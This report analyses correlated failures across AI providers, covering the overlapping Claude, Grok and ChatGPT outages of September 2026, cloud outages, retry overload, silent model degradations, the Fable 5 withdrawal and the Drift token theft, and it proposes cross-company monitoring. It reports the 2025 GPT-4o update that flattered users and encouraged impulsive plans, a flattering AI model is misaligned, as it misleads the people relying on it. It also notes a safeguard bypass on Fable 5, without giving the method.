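SpaceXAI, the maker of Grok, blamed an outage at its data centre in Memphis, Tennessee. Engadget's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* (2026) reports that the company apologised to Grok's users and its "impacted compute partners", but did not name the partners or explain what had failed. Elon Musk said the company was taking steps to prevent a repeat. Anthropic attributed Claude's errors to an infrastructure issue and did not name an outside supplier. Some people also reported trouble with Google's Gemini, but CircleID found that Google had not acknowledged a fault or recorded one in its service history.

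### Anthropic's lease in Memphis

Anthropic, one of SpaceXAI's compute partners, agreed in May 2026 to rent all the computing capacity at Colossus 1, a Memphis data centre that its rival had built, according to ITPro's *Outages at OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI should be a wake-up call*. The Information put the deal at 300 megawatts of power and more than 220,000 Nvidia chips. The rent was $1.25 billion a month, according to Constantin (2026) in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*. Constantin wrote that the owner was willing to rent out the site because engineers had struggled to connect it to two other campuses more than 10 miles away, and because its mix of chip generations made it awkward to use for Grok.

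The lease was public knowledge, but few customers would have had a reason to connect it with their own software. If the furniture retailer's agent ran on Claude with Grok as a backup, the retailer would have had contracts with two competitors and could easily have missed that one was leasing from the other.

The lease does not prove that one fault stopped both services. If Anthropic rents the whole of Colossus 1, Grok presumably runs mostly in other buildings. Unless Grok was still using part of Colossus 1, a single fault would have had to hit something the sites share, such as a power supply or a network link. SpaceXAI referred only to its "Memphis compute center". Its apology may also have been meant for another customer, since it supplies computing capacity to the coding company Cursor as well.

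### Shared building, shifted load or coincidence

If the recorded times are right, Claude began to fail seven minutes before Grok, so users moving from Grok to Claude cannot have started Claude's trouble. Users moving from Claude to Grok are also a poor explanation for Grok's failure, since SpaceXAI blamed its data centre and not a rush of new users.

The two outages may have coincided by chance, but that is unlikely. IsDown's *AI systems status report January 2026* (2026) counted 24 incidents at Anthropic that month. At that rate, the chance of one starting within seven minutes before or after a given Grok outage is a little under 1 per cent. The true chance is probably higher, because faults cluster in working hours, when companies change their systems and demand is greatest. People also calculate such odds only after a coincidence has caught their attention. Even so, a shared fault in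 Memphis is the most likely explanation for this pair, given the timing, the lease and the apology.

Claude recovered about 50 minutes before Grok. Anthropic may have moved work to its other suppliers, which include Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but outside observers could not distinguish this from a fault unrelated to Grok's that was repaired sooner.

ChatGPT is a different case because no report places OpenAI's systems in Memphis and its errors began more than an hour after the others. ITPro found that Amazon, Microsoft and Google had reported no cloud downtime that day, and Cloudflare, which relays traffic for many websites, said its services were running normally. These reports do not rule out a fault at a shared provider. In a post-mortem (a published account of an incident's cause and fix), OpenAI (2026) traced an outage on 23 July to network maintenance at an infrastructure provider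 it did not name, so other companies' customers could not tell from that account whether they depended on the same provider.

Some users on X suggested that people locked out of Claude and Grok had overloaded ChatGPT. The delay counts against this, because programs switch within seconds and most people within minutes. But the working day was just starting on the US West Coast, so displaced users and ordinary demand could have built up together. A routing error doesn't rule out a contribution from heavy load. In a separate incident, OpenAI described a routing change that overloaded a small part of its capacity, and a mistake like that does more damage when traffic is already high.

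Coincidence needs no such help. In January, IsDown counted 14 incidents at OpenAI with an average length of 3.2 hours, and Anthropic's 24 averaged 3.7 hours. If the two companies' incidents were independent, about three pairs would overlap in a month:

24 × 14 × (3.7 + 3.2) / 744 hours ≈ 3

Most of those incidents were minor. Five at Anthropic were classed as major, as the one on 3 September was. If major incidents last as long as the others, an OpenAI incident would begin during a major Anthropic one about once every three months. Uptime figures imply much less overlap. Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT and Claude downtime* reports 99.64 per cent for ChatGPT and 99.4 per cent for Claude's website over 90 days, which would mean about three minutes of overlap. Uptime gives little weight to faults that affect few users, whereas a count of incidents includes them all. Pulsetic's *Elevated errors across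 ChatGPT and Codex* (2026) lists OpenAI's incident on 3 September as minor.

Overlaps should also become more common as outages become more frequent. According to IEEE ComSoc's *Ookla* (2026), which covered four AI services, days on which a service drew more than ten times its usual number of complaints rose from six in the first quarter of 2025 to 51 a year later. If two independent services each fail twice as often, and their outages last as long as before, the outages will overlap by chance four times as often.

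| Pair | Shared facility | Shifted load | Coincidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok and Claude | Most likely, but unconfirmed | Unlikely, as Claude failed first | Unlikely, with seven minutes between them |
| Grok and ChatGPT | No known link | Possible, but no traffic figures support it | Plausible |
| Claude and ChatGPT | No reported cloud fault | Possible, since Codex is a close substitute for Claude's coding tool | Plausible |

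A few records would settle most of these questions. SpaceXAI could identify the partners and the equipment that failed, and Anthropic could say which requests it was handling in Memphis at 6:23. For ChatGPT, the most useful record would be a log of how the routing error arose. If the error came from a change engineers had scheduled the day before, the timing was a coincidence. If engineers or an automatic system had changed the routing to handle a surge of new users, shifted load was the underlying cause. Comparing that morning's traffic with the previous Thursday's would show whether there was a surge.

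OpenAI marks its incident page as having a published write-up. Neither Anthropic nor SpaceXAI appears to have published a post-mortem, and a brief one might not show whose data centres were involved. For example, Anthropic's *Elevated error rates on Opus 4.6* (2026) attributed errors on 26 and 27 March to slow networking "within our infrastructure" and said that engineers had moved the work to healthy equipment, but it did not say whose data centres housed either set of equipment.

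### Three outages with a known shared part

In three other large outages, the operator later explained which part had failed.

| Outage | Shared part | Time to recover | AI services affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Web Services, 19–20 October 2025 | The internet address record of a database service in one region | Under 3 hours for the database, more than 14 for everything | Perplexity, among others |
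| Cloudflare, 18 November 2025 | A file used by its filter for automated traffic | About 3 hours for most traffic, just under 6 for everything | ChatGPT and Claude, among others |
| Microsoft 365, 12–13 November 2026 | The gateway servers in front of its email service | Almost 24 hours for email | Copilot, and the Microsoft 365 connectors of ChatGPT and Claude |

Amazon's outage began when the Northern Virginia address of its database service, DynamoDB, disappeared from the internet directory that programs use to find it. According to Amazon's post-mortem, two automated programs that maintain the directory entry interfered with each other and left it empty. The database was still working, but programs could not find it, and other Amazon services that relied on it began to fail as well. The outage also affected customers with no obvious connection to Virginia. British bank customers could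 not use their accounts, and some owners of internet-connected mattresses could not adjust their beds.

A change to database permissions at Cloudflare doubled the size of a file that the company sends to machines across its network. The file exceeded a fixed limit, which crashed the software that handles traffic. ChatGPT and Claude both became hard to reach, a confirmed case of rival AI services failing from one cause. Downdetector, which people use to check whether other services are down, also failed. Many customers could not log in to Cloudflare's control panel, where they might have routed their traffic around the fault, because the login page relied on a Cloudflare product that had also stopped working.

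Cloudflare's status page went down at about the same time as its services, although it ran on another company's equipment. This led some engineers to suspect an attack on both, but the two failures turned out to be unrelated.

Microsoft's outage is the most relevant to agents that do office work. According to Deutscher's *Massive Microsoft outage disrupts businesses, government agencies worldwide* (2026), it began at about 12:35 p.m. Eastern Time on 12 November, and within an hour there were reports of it from 74 countries and territories. Courts delayed cases, and a British pharmacy association warned that prescriptions might be slow. Office Watch's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026) reports that no email was lost.

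In its final report, Microsoft (2026) blamed the outage on a defect in the email gateways' version of Windows, which made the gateways freeze under heavy load. A July update had introduced the defect, which did no visible harm for months. On 12 November, maintenance had reduced the gateways' capacity, traffic from the meeting service Teams had moved onto them, and North American demand was at its peak. Microsoft says its systems would normally have coped with all three at once. Slashdot's *Microsoft Blames Monster Email Outage On Software Defect Introduced In July Fix* (2026) reports that maintenance had cut capacity by 14 per cent and that more than 80 per cent of the affected gateways failed.

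Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Microsoft's Outlook and Teams outage passes 12 hours* that ChatGPT and Claude kept working, but OpenAI and Anthropic both reported problems with their Microsoft 365 connectors. If the suppliers' emails that the wholesaler's agent read were in Microsoft's cloud, the agent could not have read them that day, whichever model it used. Businesses that ran Microsoft's email software on their own servers were unaffected, so the useful backup in this case was a second way to access the email.

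### When a fallback provider helps

On 3 September, the value of a fallback for Claude depended on which provider a firm had chosen. Claude's errors lasted 173 minutes, and Grok was down for 166 of them, so it would have been almost useless as a fallback. ChatGPT's routing error overlapped with only 34 of those minutes, or 93 counting until OpenAI closed the incident. Gemini had no confirmed outage. These figures somewhat overstate the damage, because some requests still succeeded while error rates were raised.

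Ticong (2026), in *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages*, concluded that switching models does little to help when several services fail at once. That is truer for people using chat apps than for agents. The APIs for Claude and Grok failed along with their apps, but OpenAI's notice listed ChatGPT and Codex, not the API that other companies' agents use. An agent that switched from Claude to an OpenAI model may have kept working all morning. On 23 July, by contrast, OpenAI listed its API among the affected services, so agents that relied on it needed a model from another company that did not use the same infrastructure provider.

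A single company can apply the same principle by moving traffic between regions instead of between suppliers. On 19 July, maintenance took a copy of an OpenAI database out of service in one region, and the remaining copies there could not handle the full load. Automatic switching moved too little traffic away, according to OpenAI (2026). Engineers began redirecting traffic by hand at 7:46 a.m., and service was back to normal 19 minutes later.

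Moving traffic, which helped at OpenAI, made the outage at Microsoft worse. As Microsoft's gateways froze, the system automatically redistributed their load, which Noureen (2026), in *Microsoft Explains Causes of Microsoft 365 Outage*, lists among the causes of the outage. OpenAI's other regions had spare capacity and did not have the fault. At Microsoft, the gateways that took on the extra traffic could have the same defect as the frozen ones, and the extra load triggered it. If four-fifths of a group of servers stop and the rest take over all the traffic, each remaining server has to handle five times its usual load.

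### How retries and switching overload the survivor

Most programs try again when a request fails. This is sensible for a brief fault, but in a longer one it increases traffic to a service that is already struggling. If a share f of attempts fail and a program retries each failed request up to k times, then:

average attempts per request = 1 + f + f² + … + fᵏ

With up to three retries per request and half of all attempts failing, each request takes an average of 1.875 attempts, so traffic nearly doubles. If every attempt fails, traffic quadruples. Retries multiply across layers of software, so if an agent, its routing gateway and its connecting software each make up to four attempts, one request can become 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 attempts.

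Retries can keep a service down after engineers have fixed the original fault. When Amazon's database came back in October 2025, the system that manages the servers it rents out had a huge number of records to renew. The renewals took so long that they timed out before finishing and went back into the queue. Engineers had to hold back new work and restart some of the machines to clear the queue. Cloudflare had a smaller version of this problem when a backlog of logins and retries overloaded its control panel after the main repair.

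Retries don't always do this much harm. In one incident at OpenAI, they raised traffic for a while, but service recovered within 20 minutes of the worst point. Protective systems can also disrupt service. On 23 July, after engineers had restored most of OpenAI's service, the infrastructure provider's automatic defences against floods of malicious traffic switched on in more regions and blocked legitimate requests. This second disruption lasted about three hours. OpenAI does not say what set the defences off.

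Switching to another provider during an outage moves load without adding to it, but the provider that receives it may be smaller. In the Menlo Ventures survey from November 2025, Anthropic had 40 per cent of business spending on models, OpenAI 27 and Google 21. If spending is a rough guide to traffic and half of Anthropic's business traffic moved to OpenAI, OpenAI's would rise by 74 per cent. If OpenAI and Google split that traffic in proportion to their size, each company's would rise by 42 per cent. Retries would push either figure higher once requests began to fail.

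Developers can reduce this risk without knowing what anyone else is doing. Their programs can wait longer after each failure, add a random delay so that they don't all retry at the same time, and give up after a few attempts. A circuit breaker, which stops a program from sending requests to a service that keeps failing, gives the service time to recover. After the July outage, OpenAI said it would strengthen its retry limits and circuit breakers. Choosing at random among several fallbacks would also help.

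None of these post-mortems documents customers of one AI company overloading another by switching to it. Each confirmed overload happened within a single operator's systems. By the same arithmetic, overload could also spread between companies, but 3 September is at best a possible example. In an earlier cluster of outages, ChatGPT, Claude and Perplexity went down on the same morning in June 2024, as Tech Newsday's *AI meltdown* (2024) reported, and observers again suspected a wider infrastructure problem without identifying one.

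### What outage reports leave out

When a fallback works, customers notice little and the success goes unreported. If fallbacks succeeded in 95 of every 100 outages and only the other five made the news, someone relying on news reports would conclude that fallbacks hardly ever work. This reporting bias also affects estimates of shared risk, because an outage that stops three famous services attracts far more attention than 30 outages that each stop one. The four cases show that these failures can happen and how some of them unfold, but not how often a second provider keeps an agent running. The best evidence on that would be routing gateway logs, which could show each switch and whether the next attempt succeeded.

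The available reports vary in reliability. On 13 November, Microsoft attributed its outage to an earlier network upgrade, but its final report a week later described a Windows defect and three triggers. Most statements about the 3 September failures came within a day of the event, so they may be no more reliable than Microsoft's first account. Automated registers can add further errors. The OECD's *Simultaneous Outage Hits Major AI Services Worldwide* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident database, appears to describe the September failures but dates them to June 2024 and suggests a link to Microsoft's cloud. A second OECD entry, *Simultaneous Outages Hit Major AI Chatbots Globally* (2026), says that the companies confirmed a Gemini outage, although Google had not confirmed one. A count of joint failures based on this database could include the same event twice.

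Reports on single outages can also miss a shared activity, such as security patching, that causes several outages at once. In the days around the Microsoft failure, large banks, Apple and two US government agencies also had disruptions. *Are AI-driven outages the new normal?* (Mathis, 2026) quotes one journalist who thought the cluster was probably a "lumpy coincidence", but also cites experts who blamed most of the failures on attempts to fix security flaws that AI had found. If the experts are right, organisations with no supplier in common failed in the same week because they were all patching their systems, and a complete map of their suppliers would not have shown the connection.

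## Changed models and compromised tools

During an outage, programs get errors or no reply, so their developers soon learn that something is wrong. Developers get no such signal when a shared model or tool keeps answering after it has got worse or been compromised. In 2025 this happened with an update to ChatGPT, bugs in the systems that run Claude, and a sales chat agent whose access tokens had been stolen. By contrast, the failure was obvious in June 2026, when the US government made Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models.

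### Models that got worse without failing

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial in testing. One rewarded the model for the kind of answer that users marked with a thumbs-up. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the part of training that had limited flattery.

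Before the launch, some of OpenAI's expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI went ahead because its automated tests looked good and a small group of trial users liked the new version. None of the tests it required before launch measured flattery. After the launch, users complained widely (VentureBeat, 2025), and by Sunday 27 April OpenAI had recognised the problem. That night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

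OpenAI did not publish a count of the people affected. Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong* mentions ChatGPT's 500 million active users, but that figure includes people who did not open it that weekend. OpenAI's account covers only ChatGPT, not its API or the agents that other companies had built on its models, so the case is not evidence that any other company's agent changed. It is good evidence that one update can change a shared model's behaviour for a very large number of people within two days.

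Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* explains that Claude's answers got worse that August because of bugs in the systems that run the models, not because of the models themselves. The first bug, on 5 August, sent 0.8 per cent of requests for the model Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. A routine change to how Anthropic distributed traffic made this worse on 29 August, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, 16 per cent of Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong servers. Two more bugs, both from late August, interfered with how the models chose each word. One occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers.

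Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic could not at first distinguish their complaints from the normal variation in feedback, and it opened an investigation only late in the month. When complaints jumped on 29 August, its engineers did not immediately connect them with the traffic change. They fixed the routing on 4 September, 30 days after the bug appeared. The public incident log, Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), lists the problems as resolved on 17 September.

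Anthropic's tests missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations, especially those that users had not reported. The symptoms differed across platforms, so the complaints did not point to a single cause.

About 30 per cent of people using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server. This is the most specific figure on agents from any of these incidents, but it measures misrouting, not mistakes in finished code. The post-mortem gives no figure for agents that other companies had built on Claude.

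A small share of faulty requests can affect many of an agent's tasks, because an agent may call its model dozens of times during one task. If each call independently has a 0.8 per cent chance of reaching the wrong server, a task with 50 calls has a 33 per cent chance of including at least one misrouted call (1 − 0.992⁵⁰). However, Anthropic's routing was "sticky", so once a request had gone to the wrong server, its follow-ups probably would too. If every follow-up did, the bug would affect only 0.8 per cent of tasks, but from start to finish.

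Providers also make silent changes on purpose. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Anthropic secretly limited the capabilities of this model, which it released on 9 June 2026. The company backed down the next day, after AI researchers and developers accused it of "secret sabotage". Specialists were probably examining the new model closely that week, and a similar change to an older model might have gone unnoticed for longer.

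### How many tasks it takes to notice

A fallback provider helps little with this kind of failure, because switching software normally reacts to errors and delays and counts a poor answer as a successful reply. If the furniture retailer's agent had been running on Claude in August 2025, its backup would have stayed idle all month.

Some other precautions work against one cause but not another. A developer who can keep an agent on a fixed model version avoids updates like OpenAI's but not bugs like Anthropic's, which affected versions that had not changed. Using the same model through a different cloud would have helped with those bugs. Misrouted requests peaked at 0.18 per cent of Sonnet 4 traffic on Amazon's cloud service and stayed below 0.0004 per cent on Google's, and the other two bugs did not affect other companies' clouds.

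A company that checks its agent's work may still need a long time to detect a small decline. Suppose the agent normally completes a share p of its tasks correctly, and a fault lowers this to q. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the drop, with a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm, the company must check about this many tasks from before the change and as many from after it:

tasks needed = 7.84 × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / (p − q)²

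Detecting a drop in an agent's success rate from 95 to 85 per cent takes about 140 checked tasks before the change and as many after it, while detecting a drop from 95 to 94 per cent takes about 8,100 in each period. A company whose agent handles 100 tasks a day would need to check 81 days of work after the change to detect the smaller drop, much longer than Anthropic took to fix its bugs. A hundred such companies that pooled their results could detect it within a day, provided the fault affected them all similarly.

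Faults with an obvious symptom are much easier to find. A simple filter can catch Thai characters in an English reply, and Anthropic added a test for unexpected characters after the incident. It also began developing more sensitive quality tests and promised to run them continuously on the systems that serve customers. OpenAI promised to announce even subtle updates and to treat behavioural problems as a reason to stop a launch.

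Both companies also rely on users to report problems. That worked reasonably well when most users were people reading answers in a chat window or a code editor. But agents already send most of OpenRouter's traffic, and an agent running unattended doesn't report that its model is behaving strangely. Unless someone reviews what the agents produce, providers will get fewer complaints for the same number of bad answers.

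User feedback is also unreliable when a change pleases people. The trial users liked the flattering version of ChatGPT, and similar approval had helped to produce it. If a similar update made the wholesaler's purchasing agent more willing to accept a supplier's excuse for raising prices, the supplier would have no reason to object, and the wholesaler might mistake the higher prices for ordinary inflation.

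### A model withdrawn by government order

On 12 June 2026, the US government used export controls, which restrict foreigners' access to sensitive technology, to bar foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic had released both models three days earlier. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company cut off all users because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. Fable 5 returned to general use on 1 July.

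The government acted after Amazon researchers reported a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic complied but argued that weaker models on the market could do the same things. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* accepted that dangerous models probably need government oversight, but objected that officials had acted after the release, without a formal testing process or agreed thresholds. In October, Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) described the resulting arrangements as a de facto licensing system. The administration had still not published its framework for AI models, so it was unclear which ones it covered. Developers therefore had little basis for estimating how likely they were to lose a model this way.

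Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described the withdrawn model as "deployed to hundreds of millions of people", which probably means everyone who could have used it. Few companies can have built much on the model in three days. Business customers of Copilot, GitHub's coding assistant, could use Fable 5 only if an administrator had switched it on, and Mythos 5 was open only to a small number of trusted partners.

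The withdrawal affected agents at other companies. GitHub (2026) suspended Fable 5 across all its Copilot products, including a cloud agent, but kept the other Claude models running. Cosmic, which hosts website content and runs agents for customers, moved every agent on Fable 5 to an older Claude model, Opus 4.8. Tony Spiro (2026) writes in *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back*, on Cosmic's website, that the agents had no downtime and customers didn't have to do anything. This is a vendor's account of its own product, and it isn't fully reliable. For example, it mentions five hours' notice, whereas Anthropic says the order took effect immediately.

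If Cosmic's account of the switch is right, the fallback worked, but it also made the failure easier to miss. A customer who didn't see the announcement would have had an agent running on a different model without knowing it. Cosmic also left those agents on Opus 4.8 after Fable 5 returned, unless the customer switched them back. Cosmic's system chooses the best available model from the same provider, so all the agents moved to the same replacement and would still have failed together in an outage at Anthropic.

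Fable 5 also came back with a new safety filter, which Anthropic expected to block more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. When the filter blocks a request, Opus 4.8 answers instead and the user receives a notice. A person can read the notice and rephrase the request, but an agent working alone may carry on with the weaker model's answer unless its developer has planned for this.

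Access through another cloud had protected customers from most of the 2025 bugs, but it did not help here. IsDown's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026), a copy of Amazon's notice to its cloud customers, states that Anthropic had asked Amazon to revoke access for all users in all regions. A model from another company would have helped, as would an open-weight model on a firm's own servers. But governments can restrict more than one provider at a time. Sobhan's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026) reports that OpenAI faced a request to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. That request did not take a model away from existing customers, but the leading US providers are all subject to the same government. An ordinary inventory of suppliers would not show this shared dependency.

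Public incident records understated the withdrawal. IsDown's *We’ve suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* (2026) lists it as a minor incident. The web-hosting company Netlify runs a model gateway, and Pingoru's *AI Gateway* (2026) reproduces its notice that requests to Fable 5 were failing. Netlify posted the notice about 11 hours after the government's order and marked the incident resolved two days later. The model stayed unavailable for another 16 days, so Netlify's record implies a disruption of two days instead of 19.

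### Stolen access to hundreds of companies

Salesloft, a software company, makes Drift, a chat agent that businesses put on their websites to talk to visitors. Drift can connect to a business's other systems, such as Salesforce, where many companies keep their customer records. These connections use access tokens, digital keys that let one program into another without a password. In August 2025 an intruder stole Drift customers' tokens and used them to copy data from the connected systems.

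Mandiant, a security firm owned by Google, dated the start of the intrusion to 22 March, according to the summary of its investigation in Clari/Salesloft's *Trust Center*. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that the thefts from customers began by 8 August and lasted until at least 18 August. On 20 August, Salesloft and Salesforce cancelled the tokens that connected Drift to Salesforce. By then, the intruder had had some access to Salesloft's systems for about five months.

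Estimates of the number of victims depend on which organisations are counted. Enterprise Security Tech's *Google Warns of Massive Salesforce Data Heist via Salesloft Drift Integration* quotes a Google analyst who knew of more than 700 "potentially impacted" organisations. By September, 22 companies had confirmed that the breach affected them (The Hacker News, 2025). That count excludes any company that lost data without disclosing it, and some of the 700 organisations may have lost none.

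Cloudflare (2025) published the most detailed account from a customer. The intruder first got into its Salesforce records on 12 August and copied the text of its support cases on 17 August, in just over three minutes. Cloudflare learned of this from Salesforce and Salesloft on 23 August. Salesloft had cancelled the tokens three days earlier, but Cloudflare had not realised that this involved its own systems. A response within a day of the theft would have come too late to stop it, but the intruder had been looking around for more than four days beforehand.

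The theft also exposed companies that may never have used Drift. Cloudflare had the Drift chat agent on its website, and its customers had sometimes pasted passwords, logs or tokens into the support requests that were stolen. Cloudflare searched the stolen text, found 104 of its own API tokens and replaced them all. It saw no sign that anyone had misused them, and it notified the affected customers on 2 September.

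The first announcements also did not reach everyone affected. Salesloft initially indicated that customers who had not connected Drift to Salesforce were safe. On 28 August, Larsen and colleagues reported that the intruder had also read email in a very small number of Google accounts connected to Drift, and advised customers to treat every token stored in or connected to Drift as potentially compromised. The software company Elastic had received no warning but investigated because it used Drift. Its Salesforce records were untouched, but one of its email accounts had been exposed.

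Salesloft invalidated all the affected tokens at once by replacing the keys it managed centrally, but customers who had set up their own connections with API keys had to cancel those keys themselves. Salesloft then took Drift offline from 5 to 16 September to secure it, so Drift's chat window disappeared from customers' websites, including those of customers who had lost no data. Some connections to other services took longer to return.

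Salesforce had also disconnected Salesloft's main sales product as a precaution, although investigators found no evidence of intrusion there beyond limited reconnaissance. Salesloft told customers that its AI agents were "not impacted", but the agents stopped receiving new Salesforce data and kept working from the last copy they had. One of them summarised sales deals, so its summaries could have been days out of date while it appeared to work normally.

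### Time to notice and time to repair

Silent and visible failures cause delays at different stages of the response. The table shows how long each problem lasted before the company responsible recognised it, and how long the repair then took.

| Incident | From start to recognition | From recognition to repair |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT update, 2025 | About 3 days | About 2 days |
| Claude routing bug, 2025 | About 3 weeks | 1 to 2 weeks |
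| Thefts through Drift, 2025 | Up to 12 days | 27 days until Drift was back online |
| Withdrawal of Fable 5, 2026 | None | 19 days |

For Drift, the first figure is the time from the earliest known theft from a customer to the cancellation of the tokens, because Salesloft has not said exactly when it discovered the problem. The figure would be five months if measured from the original intrusion.

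The Fable 5 shutdown was recognized immediately because Anthropic switched the model off itself. The long wait that followed was for a political decision, which debugging could not speed up. OpenAI could easily reverse the ChatGPT update once it had decided the update was a mistake. Better detection would therefore have shortened the three incidents from 2025, but it would not have helped in 2026, when firms needed a replacement.

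A minor silent fault can affect as many requests as a large outage if it lasts long enough. If Sonnet 4's traffic was steady, the bug that misrouted 0.8 per cent of its requests from 5 to 29 August 2025 affected as many requests as the model would normally receive in 4.6 hours. Claude's errors on 3 September 2026 lasted less than three hours. This comparison overstates the harm from the bug, since many misrouted requests probably still got usable answers. But users know which requests failed in an outage and can send them again, while people who received a slightly worse answer because of the bug may have acted on it.

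A silent failure also leaves more to repair than an outage does once the shared part is fixed. After an outage, customers can clear their backlogs when the provider recovers. But Anthropic's fix did not correct code that Claude Code had already written, and cancelling Drift's tokens did not recover the stolen data.

### Harm that needed AI agents

The Drift theft would have done the same harm to companies running ordinary software, so it was not specific to AI agents. The intruder used the tokens directly and did not need to mislead a language model, so any website tool with the same access would have been just as useful. It was a software supply-chain attack, in which someone breaks into a supplier to reach its customers. Such attacks long predate AI agents.

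Agents can still make these attacks worse, because they need access to other systems to do their jobs. The wholesaler's purchasing agent needs the firm's email, its price lists and the ability to place orders, while a chat window that only answers common questions doesn't even need access to customer records. If hundreds of firms gave one vendor's agent as much access as the wholesaler did, someone who stole the vendor's tokens could read the firms' email and place orders for them, as well as copy support cases.

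The withdrawal of Fable 5 was also partly an ordinary software problem, since companies that rent a service always risk losing it. A model differs from other rented software in that no substitute behaves in quite the same way. Cosmic could keep its customers' agents running on Opus 4.8, but the agents might then make different choices.

The ChatGPT update and the Claude bugs required language models, but not agents. The flattering version of GPT-4o could harm people who chatted with it even if no program acted on its answers. An agent adds risk when it acts on a bad answer before anyone has read it, but it may also catch the mistake. Anthropic's figures do not show which happened more often.

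An OpenAI incident in July 2026 did depend on agents, which were meant to be isolated but became linked through shared infrastructure.

No published account of the 2025 incidents describes one causing an agent at an unrelated company to take a harmful action. For the Claude bugs, this is only weak evidence that no such harm occurred, because finding it would have required someone to compare Anthropic's dates with a company's own records. A company that had kept its agent's logs could have rechecked the agent's work with Sonnet 4 between 29 August and 4 September, when the routing bug was at its worst. It would have had to recheck all of that work, because the post-mortem gives dates and percentages but does not identify individual requests.

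## Monitoring across companies

A company's logs show when its own agents failed, but not when other companies' agents did. To find a shared fault, someone has to combine records from many companies. Ecosystem-level monitoring does this by measuring dependence and failure across many developers. A regulator, an insurer or an industry body could do the monitoring. It would need to know in advance which suppliers companies share and, once failures occur, which of them have a common cause.

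### Tracing shared suppliers

In a supplier register, each firm lists its direct suppliers and each supplier lists its own, so nobody has to know the whole chain. The furniture retailer names its software vendor, the vendor names providers A and B, and each provider names the data centres it rents. Whoever holds the register can follow these entries to find where two chains share a supplier or data centre. This works only if everyone uses the same identifier for the same company or building.

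The register also has to record which suppliers can stand in for one another. The monitor can then count how many agents would stop if each supplier failed, taking one supplier at a time. Suppose every firm uses provider A and keeps provider B in reserve. No agents would stop if either provider failed alone, but if both rent the same data centre, its failure would stop every agent. A count of contracts would miss this because no firm has a contract with the data centre.

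The monitor can measure concentration at each layer with the same sum of squared shares used earlier for model providers. Dividing 1 by that sum gives the number of equal-sized suppliers that would produce the same concentration. For example, if four model providers each serve a quarter of the agents, the sum is 4 × 0.25² = 0.25, which corresponds to four equal suppliers. If three of those providers rent from one cloud company and the fourth from another, the sum for the cloud layer is 0.75² + 0.25² = 0.625, which corresponds to 1.6 equal suppliers. A survey of model providers alone would greatly understate this market's concentration.

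### Testing many models on the same inputs

A register cannot show whether models from separate suppliers share a blind spot. To find out, a monitor would have to give many deployed models the same inputs and record which ones fail together. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* calls for "population-level correlation audits" alongside tests of individual models. It compares these audits to financial regulators' monitoring of risks that many institutions share, but does not specify who would run them or how often.

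An audit should count the inputs on which every model fails, because an average correlation between pairs can hide them. If all the models fail on a share p of inputs, the chance that a test with n inputs contains no such case is (1 − p)ⁿ. If joint failures occur once in 1,000 inputs, the auditor needs about 3,000 inputs to have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one. The auditor would also have to keep the inputs secret, or developers could train their models to pass.

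Testing finished agents would be more informative than testing models alone, but it would cost more. For example, to test the wholesaler's purchasing agent safely, an auditor would have to build simulated suppliers for it to buy from. A reasonable compromise would be to test the most widely used models often and a sample of finished agents occasionally.

### Matching incidents and changes in behaviour

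Incident reports are hard to match unless they share a format. Each should give the time of the first failure, the time someone noticed it, the supplier and model version involved, and the likely cause. The two times need separate fields because a status page may show only when the company announced the failure. Companies must also be able to revise the reported cause, as Microsoft did a week after its email outage in November 2026.

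Matching incidents by time alone would produce many false links. The European Securities and Markets Authority's *ESAs publish the first report on DORA major ICT-related incidents* states that EU financial firms reported 3,383 major technology incidents in 2025. If these had been independent and evenly spread over the year, more than half would have had another incident start within an hour before or after them. If each report had also named the supplier at fault, and two unrelated reports had a one in 20 chance of naming the same one, only about 4 per cent of incidents would have matched another by chance on both time and supplier.

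Incident reports will miss a change that nobody has noticed. To catch one, companies could track simple figures, such as how often their agents refuse a request or approve an order, and report how far each day's figure is from normal. Suppose a model update raises the refusal rate by half a standard deviation at each of 100 companies. No single company would have reason to worry, because ordinary variation raises the rate at least that much on about three days in ten. But if the companies' rates normally vary independently, the sum of their reported deviations would be five of its own standard deviations above normal, which would almost never happen by chance.

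In practice, companies' figures also move together for harmless reasons, such as a public holiday. If every pair has a correlation of just 0.05, the same shift in the total is only about two standard deviations, and chance alone would produce it about one day in 50. The monitor can remove much of this shared variation by comparing agents on the updated model with agents on other models that day, because a holiday affects both groups and the update affects only one. This comparison would not detect a fault that affects all the agents equally, such as an error in a price feed they all read.

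### What records could have settled on 3 September

When Claude, Grok and ChatGPT all failed on the morning of 3 September 2026, a supplier register could have shown immediately that Anthropic was renting a data centre in Memphis from Grok's owner. But the lease was only about four months old, so a register that firms updated once a year might not have included it. The register could also have shown whether OpenAI used any of the same buildings or network suppliers. Finding no link would have been weaker evidence than finding one, because a supplier might have left something out.

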